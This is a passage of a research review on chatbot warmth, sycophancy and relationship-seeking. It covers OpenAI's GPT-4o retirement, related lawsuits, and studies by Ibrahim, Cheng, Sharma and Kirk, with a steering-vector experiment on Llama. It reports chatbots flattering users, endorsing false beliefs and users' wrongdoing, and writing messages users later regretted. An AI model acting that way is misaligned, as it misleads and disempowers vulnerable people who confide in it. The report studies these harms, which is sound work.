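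These are changes in what communities wrote, not diagnoses, and the result pools all the events. The researchers also left out most changes that provoked no documented complaints, so their average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. Still, a developer who reduces warmth to improve users' wellbeing can't assume that the change itself will do no harm. Someone who would have been better off with a cooler chatbot from the start may still be worse off, at least for a while, when a warm one suddenly disappears.

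### Warmth returns and GPT-4o retires

By mid-October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax. Customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley's message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

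OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. A company can meet such a target by improving its product, so the target does not prove that OpenAI sacrificed safety to increase use. But daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won.

In November OpenAI released an update that it described as warmer and more emotionally aware. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. In December OpenAI added the separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which let people who miss GPT-4o's manner ask for something like it without imposing it on everyone. However, maximum warmth may be least suitable for the people who choose it.

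On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is about 100,000 people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The share understates how many users liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves.

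Users protested again despite the notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the retirement on 13 February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the posts.

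Some business customers kept GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until April. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, described a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) so that supporters could keep it running themselves. Outside developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

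### Lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI that August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over alleged harm to users or others, 30 of them about one school shooting in Canada, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*.

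In October 2026 eight US states also sued OpenAI. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The number of states therefore adds less weight to the allegations than it would if the suits were independent.

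## Experiments on warm and flattering models: accuracy, advice and user approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update changed both ChatGPT's tone and its tendency to agree, so it can't show what either change does alone. Three studies published in 2026 separate the effects better. Researchers at Oxford trained models to sound warmer and counted their mistakes. A team led from Stanford had people discuss conflicts with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that people were giving up their own judgement.

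### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on warmer replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also rewrote the replies to make them warmer, with instructions to keep the facts accurate, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 messages. The intended style included expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal language and validation of the user.

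They then asked the original and warm versions of each model 1,625 questions from four standard tests. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked, and people checked a sample of its marking.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as if a relative were asking | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
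| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the averages in the body rise above 10 only when users express sadness or a false belief. The abstract's figure therefore seems to describe such conditions rather than typical questions.

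The researchers created those conditions by adding a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference.

In other versions the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

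This result matters most for companion chatbots, because people who turn to a chatbot for comfort are often sad. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare, in which case their tests would overstate the risk.

### Checks on other explanations

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers checked for general damage. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have thought the warm models were fine. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points.

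In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. The comparison is less direct for GPT-4o than for the other two, because the researchers had to train its cold version more gently than its warm version to keep it stable.

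They also tried using a system prompt, rather than training, to make models warm. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user had stated a false belief.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

The experiment does not establish what the models learned. The warm examples included validation of the user, so the models may have learned to agree with users as well as to adopt a warm tone. That would fit the results for false beliefs, but it explains less well the extra mistakes on trivia and medical questions, where the user had stated no belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, as when people tell white lies, and that models learn this pattern from human writing.

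Ibrahim and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims. The title of their 2025 preprint said warmth training "makes" models less reliable, whereas the published title says it "can reduce" accuracy. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim says the takeaway isn't that "warmth is bad".

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that the training conversations caused much of the decline, whatever their tone. They trained three small models on about ten times as many conversations from the same public collection, once with the chatbot's replies rewritten to be warm and once with the original replies. The table averages the three models' scores on the tests that most closely match the Oxford study.

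| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy fell about as much with the original replies as with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

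If that were the whole explanation, the Oxford team's cold models should have got worse too. Model size may explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, and small models may be easier to damage. Llama-8b was the only Oxford model to lose general knowledge, and the Oxford team did not train a cold version of it. Alternatively, cold rewriting may improve accuracy by making replies more direct, which would exaggerate the contrast with warm rewriting. Training the larger Oxford models on the original replies would help settle the matter.

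Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples of tasks like those in their tests. With these included, warm training changed scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by at most 3 points. A model can evidently learn a warm tone without losing much factual knowledge.

Three models trained to be warm about everything scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model, when pressed, contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally. Other versions learned to match their tone to the task, for example by being direct for mathematics, firm with users who wanted agreement and warm for emotional support. These versions scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases, though one difference was only 7 points on a test of 125 questions. They did worse on empathy, where the uniformly warm versions got the highest score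 in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The study provides little evidence about whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. The original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time in its sycophancy test, so that rate could barely increase.

Prompts that limit warmth to emotional messages also show some promise. As Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for more warmth, its score on a mathematics test fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. When they asked it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, its score stayed within about a point of the original. But results varied greatly between models. The warmth instructions from the Oxford study raised Llama-8b's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. Perhaps the mathematics score rose because such detailed instructions helped the model reason.

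Asking models for accuracy can create the opposite problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt telling them to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often at "calibrated validation", giving users the support their situation warrants. In a smaller test, even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of four models.

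Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried a similar approach in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, training models on warm, calming replies to difficult users. This made the models harder to misuse without making them colder, but they did not test whether the models resisted users' false beliefs.

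These studies suggest that a model can be warm without being less accurate, but that training for warmth alone lowers accuracy. The least settled question is how much of the Oxford result came from warmth and how much from the training data. There is stronger evidence that a model trained to be warm in every situation becomes worse at sticking to an unwelcome answer.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

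Factual tests can't measure flattery in personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image too readily. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who thinks they did something wrong.

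The researchers tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages. They measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
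| Statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forgery | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

The study's main finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to mean percentage points, because it matches the average of the three gaps, which are 48, 51 and 47 if people's rate for harmful acts is counted as zero. Only the requests for advice offer a natural comparison with people, because the researchers chose the Reddit posts for their unfavourable verdicts.

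For the advice requests and harmful acts, the rates also leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. For the median model, 885 of the replies to the 3,027 advice requests counted, so the 87% describes only the minority of replies that clearly took a side.

The models in the study are also no longer the newest. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the study by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. The results in *FIGS* suggest this work is unfinished.

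### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in one of four conflicts. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight rounds.

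Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated the reply's quality and how likely they were to ask the same source again. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on each rating, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Quality of reply | Would return |
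|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to make amends. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, but a half-point change after one short conversation is still noticeable. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

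One possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. People may also have mistaken flattery for a fair judgement. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in a Stanford article (2026) that users know models flatter them.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the advice more highly when told it came from a person, but the flattering reply affected both groups about equally.

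The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether the flattering chatbot made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice, the disapproving one made them more conciliatory, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

It is also less clear that participants in the live chat should have apologized, because nobody had judged their real conflicts. The imagined conflicts avoided this problem but had no consequences for the participants. None of the experiments checked whether participants later apologized.

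### Tone made little difference

The first experiment also varied tone separately from flattery. Half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, how highly they rated the reply's quality, or how strongly they intended to return.

This suggests that people preferred the flattering replies because they took their side, not because they sounded friendly. If so, making a sycophantic chatbot sound less warm would do little to stop it giving bad advice. But participants read only one reply about an imaginary problem, and a warm tone may matter more over many conversations about their own lives. A study of 804 people could also have missed a small effect.

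In Cheng's study, tone did seem to affect one kind of trust, which was trust in the source's integrity. Flattery increased it when the tone was neutral, but a warm tone cancelled most of that gain. The effect was only just statistically significant, so it needs replicating. In Sun's experiment, people similarly distrusted a complimentary chatbot that also shifted towards their opinion.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

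Experiments can't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. By its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

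A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot supports false or doubtful beliefs | It confirms that the government is plotting against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgement to the chatbot | The user asks it to decide whether they are a good person |
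| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | The user sends a partner messages that the chatbot wrote, word for word |

Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each type, so the researchers didn't have to read private conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since a mild case rated moderate would count as a success.

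Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two types were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations a day.

The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A company that looked only at its overall rate would therefore underestimate the risk to people who confide in its chatbot.

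Reality distortion potential seldom came from Claude inventing facts. More often, Claude agreed too enthusiastically with something the user already believed, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on its answer. Users generally took an active part, and many asked repeatedly for validation, moral verdicts or the exact words to send.

Some conversations also contained signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

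### Thumbs-up before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three types and consistent across subjects, so it isn't merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

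Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average in conversations with signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, the low ratings fit the idea that approval can fall when people learn how the advice turned out.

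Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied. A company could therefore miss this kind of harm even if it waited to ask for ratings until people had experienced the consequences.

The comparison doesn't prove that disempowerment causes approval. Only some users rate conversations, and those who seek validation may rate more generously. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

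Companies don't usually train directly on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model trained on people's preferences. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to disempower users and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select from increasingly large sets of replies, much as Chai's reward model was used to select from four drafts.

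When the preference model had more replies to choose from, the share of disempowering replies it chose changed little. It therefore favored them less than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't screen them out, and it sometimes chose them when better replies were available. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent and the prompts were artificial, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what happens in training.

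### What approval missed

In both studies that measured approval, people preferred replies that were harmful or risky. Participants in Cheng's experiments gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to make amends, and Claude's users gave more thumbs-up to conversations that put their judgement at risk. The Oxford study fits this pattern less directly because its main results include no user ratings, though it found a problem that standard tests of ability did not detect. Meta's experience suggests that ratings might not have detected the problem either, since its model for predicting hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

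Most of this evidence concerns agreement more than warmth. Only the Oxford study trained models for warmth. Only Cheng and colleagues varied tone and flattery separately, and they found that tone alone didn't win approval. A developer who follows users' ratings may therefore end up with a chatbot that agrees too much, whether or not it also becomes too warm.

None of the three studies measured wellbeing over months. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without following any users, Cheng and colleagues questioned people in a single session, and Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time. False beliefs and unmade apologies could plausibly leave people worse off, but they could also leave them better off, for example if refusing to apologize ends a bad friendship rather than a good one.

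## The UK trial that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship

Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They measured how people rated the chatbot and how their wellbeing changed. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot most, but its appeal faded over four weeks while their attachment to it grew. How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship had no detectable effect on their wellbeing.

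The team published the paper in December 2025 and later revised it, and a few estimates differ between versions.

### More than warmth

A relationship-seeking chatbot presents itself as a person and tries to build a bond with the user. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated chatbots on six scales that together measured relationship-seeking: cold to warm, insensitive to sensitive, unsociable to sociable, impersonal to personal, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. Warmth accounts for the first few scales but not the last two, since a nurse, for example, can be warm without trying to become a patient's friend.

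If a user has a job interview coming up, a warm chatbot might tell them that nerves are normal. A strongly relationship-seeking one might add that it gets nervous too and will be thinking of them all day. Kirk and colleagues say that excessive displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may put people off at the strongest setting. The trial tested all these behaviours together, so it can't show how much of any effect came from warmth alone.

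### Learning a steering vector from paired replies

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. It processes text in 80 layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. The researchers changed the model's replies by adding a steering vector, which is another list of 8,192 numbers, to the activations at one layer. The rest of the model stayed the same.

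Kirk and colleagues learned the vector as follows:

1. They had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply. After filtering out poor cases and splitting up the longer conversations, they had 16,141 examples, of which they kept 245 for testing.
2. They added the vector to the model's activations and adjusted its numbers to make the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the relationship-avoiding reply less probable.
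3. They also subtracted the vector and adjusted its numbers to produce the opposite result. Training switched at random between adding and subtracting, so a single vector learned to work in both directions.

For each pair of replies, training uses this score:

score = d × 0.1 × (ln S − ln A)

Here S is the factor by which the vector multiplies the probability of the relationship-seeking reply, and A is the corresponding factor for the relationship-avoiding reply. d is 1 when the researchers add the vector and −1 when they subtract it. Training pushes 1 / (1 + e^−score) towards 1, using the same curve as a reward model.

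A vector that does nothing has S = A = 1, which gives a score of 0 and a value of 0.5. If adding the vector makes the relationship-seeking reply 1,000 times more probable and the other reply 1,000 times less probable, the score is about 1.38 and the value is 0.80. Small changes to each word can produce a factor this large because they multiply. If each word in a 100-word reply becomes 7% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 870 times more probable.

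The team tried vectors at 16 layers across two sizes of Llama. They chose one for layer 31 of the larger model, because it controlled relationship-seeking well without making replies much less coherent. They could then set the dose by multiplying the vector by a strength, λ:

new activations = old activations + λ × vector

The trial used relationship-seeking strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was ordinary Llama at 0, sought a relationship at positive strengths, and avoided one at negative strengths.

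### Why a vector gives a steadier dose than a prompt

A developer could instead write a system prompt telling the chatbot to be slightly, fairly or very relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues compared their vector with such prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using a language model to score replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Increasing the vector's strength by 1 raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points. The equivalent change in the prompt raised Claude's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Some of this difference may come from the models rather than the method, since the steered and prompted models were different.

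The vector's clearer advantage is that users can't easily override it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When simulated users asked the models to act less like a friend, the prompted models' scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which eliminated the intended difference, while the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points. However, that test used steering strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, and the weaker strengths in the trial may be easier to override.

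Unsteered Llama was about as easy to sway as the prompted models. The trial's main comparisons are therefore between the two relationship-seeking strengths and the two relationship-avoiding ones, leaving out people who got a strength of 0.

At vector strengths between −1 and 1, the model's scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 2–5% of normal. But as the vector steadily increased relationship-seeking, sycophancy also rose steadily, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot were therefore probably also talking to a more sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that took their side and that its tone made little difference, so agreement may explain some of the appeal of relationship-seeking in this trial.

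### Four weeks of conversations

The main study began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them took part in the final session. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned three things for each person:

- **Strength:** one of the five settings from −1 to 1.
- **Topic:** either emotional and personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships, or UK political issues. In political conversations, the chatbot argued in favour of a policy.
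- **Memory:** whether the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations.

These make 20 combinations with about 100 people each, but the main analyses pool them, so a comparison of strengths, for example, includes people with both kinds of topic, with and without memory. People dropped out of the groups at similar rates, so the comparisons between groups are fair.

A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomized the chatbot's settings within this study too, but they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from those who sign up for one session, so comparing the two studies can't establish the effects of repeated use.

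### The appeal of relationship-seeking faded

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. They rated it most likeable and engaging at a strength of 0.5, and less so at 1. The researchers tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at full strength to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Incoherent replies are a less likely explanation, because the preliminary study found replies were still coherent at that strength.

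In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the relationship-seeking chatbots lost appeal and partly because people grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. A company that tested only first conversations would overestimate the lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. The groups did not differ in how helpful they found their chatbots.

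But it would still pick the chatbot that people found more engaging at the end of the month. If that chatbot's lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but it could also level off. The trial was too short to show whether people would eventually prefer a chatbot that doesn't seek a relationship.

The topic mattered too. Emotional conversations were more engaging than political ones at first, but their appeal fell faster.

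Participants were paid to continue, so the ratings include people who might otherwise have given up. This makes the decline easier to see than in a company's own data, where the most bored users leave and stop giving ratings.

### Commercial models were close to the peak

Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave each model the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on average. The team scored replies from the steered Llama the same way, to put commercial models on the trial's scale. Typical recent models had a strength of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 that participants liked most.

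We would expect this rise if companies train models on people's immediate preferences, but companies may also have made their models more sociable on purpose. If an increase of 1 in strength adds about 2.4 points, as in the earlier comparison with prompts, then 0.95 points a year corresponds to about 0.4 units of strength a year. At that rate, models would go from 0.3 to 0.5 in roughly six months. However, a company that follows user preferences should stop near the peak, so the trend need not continue beyond it.

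The estimate is approximate because it relies on a language model's scores. The team also tested the models through a programming interface, whereas companies' own apps add system prompts that can make a chatbot more or less sociable. The estimate doesn't cover any models released in 2026.

### Attachment grew as liking fell

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress and use it as their main weekly measure of wanting. It grew over the month among participants who talked to relationship-seeking chatbots, even as they found those chatbots less appealing.

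Participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot, but their sense that it understood them and that they had a connection with it fell by 1.7 points a week on average. It fell faster when the chatbot sought a relationship more strongly.

Emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot more and feel more comfortable confiding in it. In the first week, people discussing emotional topics scored about 7 points higher for reliance than those discussing politics, and by the fourth week, 10 points higher. The gap in comfort with confiding grew from 4 to 9 points. Some of this is unsurprising, since people have more reason to share personal thoughts when talking about their relationships than about NHS reform.

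At the end of the month, participants also reported their intentions and beliefs. The table shows the effects in points on 0–100 scales.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Sees the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Finds that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

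Each week, participants rated whether the chatbot was more like a friend or a tool, and on average they still saw it as more of a tool. Most doubted that AI is really conscious, though relationship-seeking raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points. Intentions to seek companionship, like ratings of engagingness, were highest at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5.

A single session had no detectable effect on people's intentions to use AI for company when they were asked a month later, which suggests that repeated conversations matter. The researchers did not report whether participants actually went on to use AI this way. They also couldn't use attendance to measure how much participants wanted to talk to the chatbot, because they were paying them to come back.

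### The choice to say goodbye

People may just be polite when they say they are sad to stop talking to a chatbot, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye. After the final survey, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. The pay was the same either way.

Forty-four percent of participants chose to say goodbye. They reported much higher separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye (66 versus 36 out of 100), which suggests that the weekly question measured more than politeness.

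The test provides less support for relationship-seeking causing attachment. Goodbyes were most common at a strength of 0.5 but also fairly common at −1, and the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. The researchers suggest that people at −1 were curious how such a functional chatbot would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other strengths.

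After a single session, only 28% of people said goodbye. After a month, the share was about 1.6 times as high. The paper says that participants were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but that figure compares odds, not shares. Since the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, some of the difference may reflect who signed up. People could also say goodbye after a month of daily conversations out of ordinary politeness, as they would on the last day of a temporary job.

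### Four patterns of liking and wanting

Averages can't show whether the same people came to want the chatbot more and like it less, so Kirk and colleagues estimated the trend in each person's ratings and sorted participants into four groups. They used separation distress to measure wanting, and likeability and engagingness to measure liking.

| | Liked the chatbot more over time | Liked it less over time |
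|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it more over time** | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| **Did not want it more** | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.4% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. Membership in this group depends on the direction of two trends, so it includes someone whose sadness at the end of the week rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of participants were becoming addicted.

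Across all participants, wanting rose in about 68% and liking fell in about 42%. If these changes were unrelated, about 29% of people would show both, the pattern associated with addiction. The actual figure was 23%, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because chance fluctuations should affect both groups equally. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the dependency pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Another version of the paper gives one in 20, or 5 percentage points.

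Emotional topics had a similar effect, of one extra person in 28. A relationship-seeking chatbot that discussed emotional topics, the combination closest to how people use companion chatbots, had an effect of one extra person in 12, or about 8 percentage points, compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot that discussed politics.

The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for an increase. This makes it easier for an increase to count as significant than in the usual two-sided test. The effect of relationship-seeking would probably have been significant in a two-sided test too, but the effect of emotional topics probably wouldn't have been.

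Relationship-seeking seems to make this pattern modestly more common. We don't know whether the pattern leads to anything like dependence, because four weeks is too short to see whether these people would struggle to stop.

### No detectable effect on wellbeing

Participants answered questions about depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before the trial and at the end. The answers overlapped a good deal, so Kirk and colleagues combined them into an emotional health score, which mostly reflected mood, depression and anxiety, and a social health score, which mostly reflected loneliness and social contact.

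The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This narrowly rules out an average effect as large as the 0.06 standard deviation improvement among people who left Facebook for six weeks. Another version of the paper reports a less precise estimate of −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06), which does not rule out an effect of that size. In that version, the estimated effect on social health was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13), which is also compatible with no effect. Memory had no detectable effect on either score.

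Relationship-seeking improved people's mood, but the effect weakened over the month. Participants rated their mood just before and after each conversation, and those with relationship-seeking chatbots came away about 3 points more positive on average than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The benefit from relationship-seeking chatbots shrank by 0.12 points per session, while relationship-avoiding chatbots showed a smaller decline that could have been chance. At those rates, the difference between the groups would shrink by about 1.5 points over the month, so it probably did not disappear.

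Kirk and colleagues conclude that relationship-seeking AI may imitate human relationships without providing their benefits. But the trial counts as much against an average harm to wellbeing as against an average benefit. On these results alone, a developer could argue that relationship-seeking is a matter of taste, since people enjoyed it more and were no worse off after a month.

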